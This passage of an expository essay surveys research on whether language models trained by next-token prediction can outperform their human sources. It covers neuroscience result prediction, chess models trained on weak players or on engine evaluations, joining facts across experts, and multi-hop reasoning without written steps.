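Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage to memory. They give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which a reader can complete only by knowing that he was born in Tupelo. They cite an analysis of reading times in which proper names were much more predictable for models than for readers, and the difference was greater for larger models. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of 12. Models also keep an exact record of the text in front of them, so they can predict the second copy of a repeated passage almost perfectly, which people cannot do. Oh and Linzen call the evidence on long-term memory preliminary because it is correlational.

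Neither kind of memory is deep reasoning, since a reader who could look up Elvis's birthplace and turn back to an earlier page would make the same predictions. Buck and colleagues give another reason for the models' advantage, which is that much of next-token prediction is guessing sentence structure and word choice. A predictor has to estimate how common each possible continuation of a sentence is, while a writer needs only one good one. Someone who reasons well has little need to learn whether web writers prefer "however" or "but".

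The 2022 contest therefore shows that a model can have a lower loss than humans without reasoning better than they do. GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, predicted web text better than the players did, even though people write more coherently and can solve much harder mathematics problems. But the contest doesn't show that reasoning is useless for prediction, because the models had learned so many more facts and phrases than the players that they could have won despite reasoning worse. Comparing models that have equal loss but differ in reasoning ability is a better way to separate the effects of knowledge and reasoning.

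### BrainBench

People should do better on text from their own profession, where they know most of the relevant facts. They should do better still when prediction seems to require understanding, as with the results of scientific experiments, one of Yudkowsky's examples of text that its writer could not have worked out in advance. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, using a set of questions called BrainBench.

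The test used 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each, keeping the background and methods but changing the result. They might swap the roles of two brain regions or turn a decrease into an increase, adjusting the other sentences so that the abstract still made sense. The task was to pick the real abstract. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, so the test used exactly what next-token training teaches.

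The 171 human experts had an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience, and each judged a few abstracts. They were right 63.4% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the experts. Counting only answers from people who rated themselves most expert on the abstract raised the human score to just 66.2%. The models came out in 2022 and 2023, and some had only 7 billion parameters. Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation, so the ability came from predicting text rather than from later training.

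The abstracts might simply have been in the models' training data. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. A memorized passage has low perplexity even though the program compresses it poorly. The Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet, showed this pattern, but the abstracts did not. The check cannot rule out that an abstract appeared once in the training data, because papers known to be in a model's training data gave much the same results as papers known not to be. More convincingly, the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were likelier to have been online in some form, than on later ones. A small model trained only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which could not have included the abstracts, also did well.

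The models' accuracy fell sharply when they saw only the sentences containing the altered finding, so they had been relying on the rest of the abstract and not just on which finding sounded more plausible. Surrounding the finding with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield recovered only part of the loss, so the models must have been using details of the particular study.

Luo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on another 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience from 100 journals, and its accuracy rose by only 3%. The model had presumably learned most of the useful neuroscience already.

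### Pooled patterns or inference about mechanisms

The models may have outperformed the neuroscientists by combining thousands of weak regularities, such as which brain regions tend to appear with which tasks and which drugs tend to reduce which signals. That would be breadth, since no neuroscientist can read all the papers those regularities come from. Alternatively, the models may have inferred how the mechanism under study would behave in the experiment, which could be depth, but only if experts with the same papers in front of them could not do it.

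Luo and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation. They suspected that results in neuroscience follow from many noisy signals across subfields, in which case a chain of thought would not help. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024) supports this view. After training only on neuroscience papers, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about the same as the experts. A model of that size can hardly reason, so reasoning can't be necessary for matching experts on this test.

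Reasoning might still be necessary to beat the human experts by 18 points. The preprint of *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* gives scores for models in between. A GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained on the same papers, reached 72%. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters and carefully selected training text, reached 82.5%. Accuracy thus rises with model size and text quality, which we would expect whether models were learning more patterns or learning to reason.

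In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models on the same papers with the text reversed letter by letter, and reversed the test too. These models did as well as the ones trained on normal text, and the largest again beat the experts. A model trained this way reads an abstract's conclusion first and its methods last, so it judges whether the methods suit a result it has already read rather than predicting the result from the methods. Learned associations between methods and findings would be enough for this, but the experiment doesn't prove that the models rely on them, because a model that understood the mechanism behind a finding could also use that understanding in both directions.

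The drop in accuracy on single sentences doesn't distinguish pattern matching from inference either, since a model would need the methods section for both. The abstracts are also a flawed test of prediction, because researchers knew the results when they wrote the opening sentences and may have chosen background that led up to the finding. Brahe recorded each position of Mars without knowing where it would be next month, so his entries could not contain such hints. The experts saw the same hints as the models, but a model trained on hundreds of thousands of abstracts may be better at detecting them.

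The models and the experts also found different abstracts difficult. Difficulty correlated at 0.75 between models but only 0.15 between models and people. According to Luo and colleagues, combining human and machine judgments gave better results on BrainBench than either alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* studied such combinations on 100 further abstracts that GPT-4 had altered. Combining may help because the experts knew things the models did not, which would mean the models fell short even on breadth, or because it reduces noise in the judgments.

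An experiment could distinguish breadth from depth by giving the neuroscientists the relevant papers and plenty of time, then checking whether they caught up with the models. The BrainBench experiments did not include this comparison. Until someone makes it, pooled patterns are the better explanation, because they account for the results of the tiny models and those trained on backward text without assuming abilities those models are unlikely to have.

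### Later and unpublished results

Predicting what an experiment will find is much harder than choosing between two abstracts. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The studies all appeared after March 2025, so that the models would not have been trained on them. Each question described the set-up and required a prediction of the outcome, as a choice from a list, a number or a free description. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and a separate group of human experts scored about 20%, so the best models did better than the experts but were still usually wrong.

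The experts were better than the models at judging when they would be right. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on outcomes they thought highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they judged the outcome to be. Giving the models background facts chosen by specialists raised their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average. Missing facts therefore explain few of the failures, and Sehwag and colleagues attribute many of the rest to faulty logic. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now about a year old.

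Newer models had similar trouble with probabilities in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, by Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026). The researchers gave models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. One such hypothesis might be that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a line of cancer cells. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But their probabilities were so far off that both models scored no better overall than a forecaster who always says 50%.

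Igoe and colleagues then trained a much smaller open model on 32,000 such questions in each of three fields, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. The best version ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. Letting the trained model reason in writing before it answered did not improve its results, as Luo's team had suspected for neuroscience. When a version was trained on two of the fields and tested on the third, its probabilities were still roughly calibrated, but it was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. It had learned facts and patterns particular to each field rather than a general skill at weighing evidence.

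Similarly, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past outcomes matched or beat frontier models at predicting which of two AI research ideas would work better. If this task depended mainly on reasoning about why an idea would work, the frontier models should have done better than the small ones.

Unpublished studies are the best protection against memorization, and the strongest results on them come from social science. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and nearly as strongly for unpublished experiments that it could not have read about. GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters. Survey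 experiments probably suit a text predictor best, because its training text is full of people reacting to things they have read. The correlations were low for field experiments, which observe what people do in everyday life.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the models may have recalled some of the answers. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) guards against this by using the plans that economists register before a study. The models had no internet access, and the researcher left out papers whose results were already public. For the remaining 39 papers, the forecasts seemed accurate enough to help decide which studies to run.

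Tests on unpublished AI research have been small. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a system on ideas that had never appeared online and that had taken experts about 103 hours each to carry out. The system had to predict whether each new idea would beat the standard method. It was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. A larger test, *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), asked GPT-5 to predict models' scores in various studies from a description of each study. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the real scores but were off by 15 points on average.

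## Chess models trained on the games of weak players

The neuroscientists who took BrainBench may have scored lower than the models because they had read fewer papers. But in chess, both players have all the relevant information in front of them. If a model trained only on the games of weak players beats all of those players, access to more facts can't be the reason.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models on the games of weak players. Two of the three played far better than any of those players, and the researchers could explain the improvement without assuming deeper reasoning.

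### Why an exact copy cannot win

Zhang and colleagues give a precise definition of a model outperforming its sources, which they call transcendence. There are *k* experts, in this case chess players, and each chooses moves with certain probabilities. Every move earns a reward, such as the chance of winning the game after it. Let *R*(*f*ᵢ) be the average reward of player *i* over some set of positions, and *R*(*f*) the average reward of the model. The model transcends if

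$$R(f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

which means that it does better than the best player, not just better than the average one.

A model with the lowest possible loss can't do this. As with the battle dates in the first section, the loss is lowest when the model gives each move the same probability as the players do on average. The model is then an equal mixture of the players, so its reward is the average of theirs:

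$$R(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that perfectly copies the players blunders as often as they do. Its performance is an average of theirs, so at best it equals the strongest player.

The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any question. The lawyer and the chemist did not fit this assumption because each wrote mainly about one field, so a model that copied them exactly could still beat both overall. Chess players don't divide up positions this way.

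To beat the players, the model has to choose moves with different probabilities from the ones it predicts. Developers can do this by adjusting a setting called temperature, written τ. The program raises each predicted probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature close to 0 gives almost all the probability to the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always playing the most likely move would beat the best expert.

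So next-token training rewards an accurate estimate of what weak players do, not the better play itself. The improvement comes from how people use that estimate afterwards.

### Three players and a vote

Suppose the training games come from three players. Anna misplays openings, Boris misjudges attacks on the king, and Clara misplays endgames, but each finds the best move everywhere else. If the three kinds of position are equally common, each player finds the best move two thirds of the time.

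In an endgame, Anna and Boris play the best move and Clara does not, so the model gives the best move a probability of 2/3. The best move gets the same probability in openings and in attacks on the king. If the model picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, it is right two thirds of the time, like each player. But if it always plays the most likely move, it is right every time, because the other two players in effect outvote the one who is weak in that kind of position.

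A low temperature can make the best move likely even when players choose it less than half the time. In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) give an example with two players who both usually get a position wrong. Suppose each plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that the other never makes. Averaging the two players gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.3. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of the best move to about 90%.

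One player can be enough if the mistakes are random. If an otherwise perfect player picks a legal move at random 30% of the time, then in a position with 30 legal moves, the best move has a probability of 0.71 and every other move has 0.01, so the most likely move is always the best one. One player who knows the best move can also outvote two who are guessing. If the guesses are spread evenly over the 30 moves, the best move gets about 36% of the combined probability and each of the others gets about 2%.

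### Models that had seen only weak players

Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the games in which neither player was rated above a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They called the models ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. An average player is rated around 1500, so even the highest cap excluded every strong player.

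The models learned by predicting the next character in written game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

The researchers rated each model from 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, whose ratings they had measured on Lichess. At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1300 reached about 1500 and ChessFormer 1000 reached about 1450, which is 450 points above its cap. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a lead that large should score about 93%. At ordinary temperatures neither model beat its cap, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

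The first version of Maia, a model trained to predict human moves, had already shown the same effect. It learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200 but played at about 1500, and Zhang and Malach say it gave them the idea for their study. Its latest successor, Maia-3, may have the same tendency. Marcus (2026) reports in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* that Maia-3 plays too strongly when set to a low rating, though Marcus built a competing bot and may not be impartial. The training data may be part of the cause. People blunder most when they are short of time, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chessformer* that they left out moves made under time pressure when they trained Maia-3.

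### Where the improvement comes from

A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Zhang and colleagues tested whether low temperature mainly prevents such blunders by having ChessFormer 1000 play 100 games at a temperature of 0.001. For each move it made, they also sampled 100 moves from the same model at the ordinary temperature. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after each move.

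Low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The chance changed little in most positions but rose by more than 5 points in some. The model made fewer disastrous moves but still usually missed the best one, playing Stockfish's first choice on 29.6% of moves, up from 22.6%.

The researchers thought that ChessFormer 1500 had failed because its training games were less diverse. In their view, random slips explain the difference between 1000-rated and 1500-rated players, but not the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Beyond some level, players lose because they do not understand something, and their opponents' games contain the same misunderstanding.

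To test this, they sampled a million games from each training set and found the positions that occurred more than 100 times. They then measured the entropy of the moves played in those positions, which is high when players choose many different moves and low when they mostly agree. As they had expected, entropy was highest for the games capped at 1000 and lowest for those capped at 1500.

This evidence is fairly weak, partly because there were only three models to compare. Also, positions that occur more than 100 times are mostly openings, where several moves may be equally good, while decisive blunders tend to come later. A small artificial experiment gives clearer support, because the researchers could control how much the experts differed. Five simulated experts each sorted data points into ten classes using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. The model trained on their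 answers beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

All three ChessFormers ended up near 1500, so perhaps a network of that size simply can't play any better. A later comparison makes this unlikely. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, had many public chess models play 1,000 games each against Stockfish, limited to a strength of 2000. ChessFormer 1500 got a rating of 1733. Chess-GPT, a model of the same size whose training games had no such cap, got 1873. (Stockfish's scale differs from that of Lichess, so we can compare these two numbers with each other but not with the cap of 1500.)

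### Better than every author, but not deeper

Chess players already have every relevant fact, so the test for depth is whether they could find the move given enough time. The most likely move is usually one that many weak players would find at the board. ChessFormer 1000 therefore avoids blunders for a whole game, which none of the players whose games it was trained on could do, but it does so with moves that those players could have played.

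After about 15 moves, the model can't just count votes, because almost every position is new. It has to generalize from other games to estimate what weak players would do, but it is still estimating their judgment. Zhang and colleagues write that they found no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning", only the removal of errors.

Sampling at a low temperature can't correct mistakes that most players share. Suppose that Anna and Boris both capture a pawn that is a trap, and only Clara leaves it alone. A model trained on their games gives the capture a probability of 2/3. At a temperature of 1 it avoids the trap a third of the time, but at a temperature near 0 it almost always captures the pawn. This is why, as Abreu and colleagues note, denoising works only while errors are uncorrelated. Nearly every 1000-rated player will miss a deep combination, so no number of their games will produce a majority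 for it.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, where many errors are presumably isolated mistakes. We should not expect lower temperatures to help with a misconception that most writers hold.

### Learning from an engine

The result is very different when the training data come from a source stronger than any human. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million Lichess games but ignored the moves people played. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, spending a twentieth of a second per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single computer process about 24 years.

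They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. They divided the chance of winning into 128 ranges, and the model assigned a probability to each, much as a language model does to each token. To play, the model evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the best expected result. Unlike Stockfish, it does not search through the possible replies.

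In blitz games against people on Lichess, with only a few minutes per side, the largest model reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorization, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But its rating against other programs was only 2299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such models because of this gap, and because nobody has tested them in slow games, where people have time to calculate. Stockfish also chose the model's moves when the game was already clearly won, because the model sometimes failed to finish such games.

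Even so, the results contrast clearly with ChessFormer's. ChessFormer 1000 beat its source by about 450 points but was still an average player. The model of Ruoss and colleagues could beat nearly all humans but fell about 400 points short of its source, Stockfish, which had a rating of 2713 against other programs when given the same time limit. Stockfish makes few random mistakes that a vote could remove. The model lacked Stockfish's ability to search, and could only partly make up for this by evaluating the current position well.

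Newer models without search are stronger. Monroe and colleagues trained one on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. It was rated 2374 with a single forward pass per move and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move, compared with 2299 on the same scale for the largest model of Ruoss and colleagues. Miłosz and colleagues trained a released Leela network further by having it play itself without search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed. A version trained only on puzzles became the best at solving them but lost about 260 rating points, so a high puzzle score is not good evidence of strong play.

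### Engine games in web text

People post many chess engine games online, often without knowing why the engine played as it did. To predict these games well, a model has to predict the engine's moves, and the surest way to do that is to play like the engine. This suggests that human text doesn't limit a model to human ability or, as with Brahe's records, to the ability of the person who wrote it down.

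The reward per move could be substantial. If a model with human-level judgment gives the engine's move a probability of 0.25 and a stronger model gives it 0.5, the stronger model saves 1 bit each time that move is played. Ruoss and colleagues also show that a transformer can learn much of what an engine knows. This is the best evidence that the argument applies to models that training can produce, and not only to a perfect predictor.

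However, a game record contains much less information than their training data, because it shows which move the engine chose but not how good the other moves were. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small models only to copy Stockfish's choice, the models solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for models trained on evaluations of every move. Much of the difference came from the number of examples, since each position provides one chosen move but about 30 evaluations. Enough game records might therefore produce strong play, but they make up a tiny part of web text, and a language model has many other things to learn.

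Early evidence from a real language model fits this. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was not built to play chess, but it could continue a written game record. Ruoss and colleagues rated it 1755 against other programs, more than 500 points below their largest model. But in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) found that it correctly predicted the next move in human games 53.7% of the time, more often than the original Maia models. It seems to have learned mostly how people play, which is what most game records show.

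Later chatbots did not do much better at first. Badanin cites a 2025 test in which no general-purpose language model beat a version of Maia trained on the games of 1100-rated players. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported no known example of a language model reaching competition level by reasoning in words. That changed within months, when Badanin measured a rating of 2354 for Queen, a language model connected to a separate network that reads the board. Such specialized systems don't show what a model can learn from web text alone.

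The argument also leaves open whether a model can reason more deeply than every source it learned from. A language model that learned to play like Stockfish would be superhuman at chess, but only because it learned from an engine that was already superhuman. Few subjects have a comparable source of text.

### How far human games can go

Models trained only on human games have become much stronger than ChessFormer, mainly because they were trained on games by better players. Badanin trained CHSM8 on 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. In the same test against Stockfish, the models always played their most likely or best-rated legal move without searching ahead.

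| Model | Parameters | Training source | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1500 | 51 million | Games of players rated up to 1500 | 1733 |
| CHSM8 | 210 million | Games of players rated 1800 or more | 1837 |
| Allie 2.0 | 5.6 billion | Human games | 2232 |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | Human games | 2271 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, small | 9 million | Stockfish's evaluations | 2403 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, large | 270 million | Stockfish's evaluations | 2505 |

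The smallest engine-trained model did better than Allie 2.0, which has about 600 times as many parameters. Maia-3 predicts human moves very well, matching 57.1% of them in tests by Monroe and colleagues, and Badanin had set it to imitate players rated 2800. The source of the training data evidently matters more here than model size.

Imitating one very strong player does not help much either. Badanin trained a version of CHSM8 further on games by strong players, which raised its rating to 1890, and then trained copies of it on the games of individual players. The copy trained on the games of Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, reached 1903, which is well within the margin of error of 1890. The copy trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games improved at predicting his moves, from 54.1% to 57.2%, but it did not learn the calculation behind them, and its rating fell to 1850.

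*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a system that combines copies of a chess language model, each tuned to one grandmaster, with a component that learned which copies to rely on in each position. Every copy played better than the original model, perhaps because the original was weaker than Badanin's, and the combined system played better than any single copy.

These results bear on Sutskever's idea of asking a model what a person of great insight would do. Another version of CHSM8 accepts written requests such as "You are Magnus Carlsen in his prime". According to Badanin, asking it to play well or badly has no effect on its strength. This is not a fair test of the idea. All the players in that stage of training were rated at least 2200, so the model had little chance to learn what separates strong play from weak.

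The first version of Allie is a better test because it learned from players of every level and received their ratings as part of its input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had it play thousands of blitz games against people on Lichess. When it sampled its moves to imitate players at its opponent's level, it performed at 1134 against 1100-rated opponents, about what an exact copy should do, but at only 2136 against 2500-rated opponents. Always playing the most likely move for a 2500-rated player raised the second figure to 2260, still well below the players it was imitating.

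A likely reason is that a strong player's moves are harder for a model to reproduce. A weak player's moves are fairly easy to imitate, and voting cancels out many of the mistakes. A strong player's move may depend on several minutes of calculation in a slow game, or several seconds in blitz. The model has to predict that move in one forward pass, and voting can't supply the missing calculation.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues then let Allie search. It explored an average of 50 possible continuations before each move, searching more when it predicted a human would think longer. It evaluated the resulting positions using only what it had learned from the results of human games. Its performance rating against 2500-rated opponents rose from 2136 to 2528. Allie had learned enough from human games to play at that level, but it needed more computation to do so.

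## Joining facts that no single author held together

Both players in a chess game can see the whole board, so the chess models had nothing to gain from joining facts that different players held. In science, a model might gain a lot from doing this, because one group of researchers may know half of an answer while another group, who publish in different journals, know the other half.

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, found such a case in 1986. *EpiphaNet*, an article about software for finding hidden connections in research, describes his method. He began with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, especially in the cold. A few reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched for papers on blood that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet made blood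 thinner and red cells more flexible. Together, the two sets of papers implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Swanson called such sets of papers "complementary but disjoint", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, and went on to find others, including papers that together linked magnesium to migraine. A small randomized trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), partly confirmed the idea about fish oil. Its 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, and the researchers timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. Fish oil helped patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not those who had it because of another disease.

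This discovery depended on breadth, by the test of handing over the facts, because a Raynaud's specialist who had read the fish oil papers could have reached the same conclusion. Breadth can therefore produce new knowledge if someone connects the facts. A language model trained on both sets of papers has all the facts it needs, but it is less clear that predicting text teaches it to connect them.

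### Simulated experts in an invented world

Abreu and colleagues used simulated experts to test this, along with denoising and selection, the two other ways a model can outscore the people who wrote its training text. They started from a network of real facts in Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o-mini replace all the names with invented ones, so that no model could already know the answers. The resulting world had about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. Each expert had its own version of these facts, often with errors, and wrote paragraphs of sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs and tested how many of the true facts it could complete.

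In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the experts' false beliefs rarely agreed. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and 80 give wrong ones. If the wrong answers are spread over 400 other places, each of those places is named by 0.2 experts on average. As with the chess models, the advantage disappeared when the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.

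Voting can't correct a misconception that most people share, but selection can if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of chemistry questions correctly, and a chemist does the reverse. On an even mix of the two kinds of question, each is right half the time. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text and the chemist wrote 80% of the chemistry text, a model that copies the text exactly is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. If each wrote half the text on both subjects, the model is right only 50% of the time.

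Abreu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two experts, *a* and *b*. Let *r*ₐ(*x*) be how well expert *a* does on question *x*, and *g*ₐ(*x*) the share of the text on that question that *a* wrote. An exact copy can beat both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

which means that whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. In the example, the average is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 when the experts keep mostly to their own subjects, and zero when they don't.

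In the experiment, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects. The researchers varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew, from never writing about subjects they knew nothing about to writing down a fifth of the facts in those subjects, usually wrongly. The model became more accurate as the experts became stricter, and with enough experts it was almost perfect, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

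Because non-experts far outnumber experts, even a little writing outside one's own subject can make false statements more common than true ones. Suppose one expert is always right about a subject and 99 other people share the same false belief about each fact in it. If the expert writes about every fact and the others each write about a fifth of them, there are about 20 false sentences for every true one. The true answer is the most common only if the others each cover less than about 1% of the facts.

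### Questions that fall between two experts

To test composition, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert a single cluster of related facts and no false beliefs. They asked two-hop questions, which take two facts to answer, such as "What is the award received by the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis?" If one expert knows that Ithryndor Glaciaris wrote the screenplay and another knows that Glaciaris won the Xyphorian Starblossom, neither can answer the question, and neither will have written the answer down.

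The model was Llama 3.2, with a billion parameters. Its training text contained 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-hop sentences, which taught it what a two-hop question looks like. Each two-hop sentence combined two facts from the same expert. The test questions all needed facts from two different experts.

The model recalled single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the two-hop questions. Always guessing the most common answer of the right kind, such as the most common award, would have scored 20%. If the model guessed this way whenever it failed to join the facts, it joined them on only about one question in six. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added two-hop sentences to the training text, but they ran out because each expert knew a limited number of pairs of connected facts. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy to 37%,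 while rewriting the two-hop sentences made no difference.

Letting the model write down the middle step helped much more. When it named the screenwriter before giving the award, it answered over 60% of the questions. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns composition into selection. Once the model has written "Ithryndor Glaciaris", it only has to say which award Glaciaris won, and one of the experts has answered that in the training text. A chain of thought can therefore split a question that no expert could answer into two parts, which the model can answer by imitating first one expert and then another.

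The poor result without a written step is surprising, because joining facts should have been the simpler solution to learn. Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner biased toward simple solutions will join facts once memorizing the answers takes more storage than joining them. Their model had to store 54,500 single facts either way, but a general rule for joining them could have spared it from storing another 80,000 answers.

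A transformer may not achieve this full saving. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work that traced how trained models answer two-hop questions. The lower layers find the middle term, here the screenwriter, and the upper layers use it to look up the answer. A forward pass goes through the layers only once, so a fact stored only in the lower layers can't be used for the second step. A model that stored every fact twice, once low and once high, would save only about 25,500 entries instead of 80,000. Training would also have to produce this arrangement gradually, with no direct way to copy a fact from one layer to another.

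### Two hops within a short prompt

Part of the difficulty might be recalling facts from training. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed the need for recall by putting all the facts in the prompt. The prompt gave three people's birth years ("Ann was born in 1987") and then paired three other people with them ("Bob was born in the same year as Ann"). The model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". The prompt was about 100 tokens long, and picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

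Allen-Zhu trained ordinary transformers and three alternative designs, with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of carefully filtered web text and did no further training. All of the models scored within 5 percentage points of random guessing except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50%. If those transformers guessed when they could not work out the answer, they joined the facts about a quarter of the time. Their advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the sentences.

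A simpler test shows that the difficulty came from joining the facts. When the prompt stated the right year directly, the transformers found it at least 99.5% of the time, with or without the 500 extra tokens. Adding three worked examples to the two-hop prompt made no noticeable difference, so the models probably understood the task.

These models were trained on a trillion tokens, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and learned a great deal from them. The best matched Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on a set of standard tests, with about one fifteenth of the training text. Yet they could hardly manage a second step of reasoning that a child could do. These models are small by current standards, however, and Allen-Zhu expects larger ones to learn the skill.

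### Larger and newer models

For several years, making models larger did not seem to help them combine facts. In 2023 Ofir Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows both facts, and found that it did not shrink as models grew. Later research found that larger models got better at the first step but hardly any better at the second.

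The results also depended heavily on the kind of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models still joined the facts 80% of the time when the middle term was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

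Recent models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Technetium's atomic number is 43, and George de Hevesy won the 1943 prize. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Always giving the most common answer would have scored less than 5%.

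| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because it has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some answers may still have used hidden reasoning.

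Greenblatt also found that Gemini's two-hop score rose from 46% to 60% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute. Part of the limit was therefore available computation rather than missing knowledge.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage about four or five hops without writing anything down, even when some of the facts were fairly obscure. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol managed two or three. The post's author suspects that looping makes this much easier. A looped model passes its internal values through the same layers more than once, so a fact stored in an early layer is available again for the second step.

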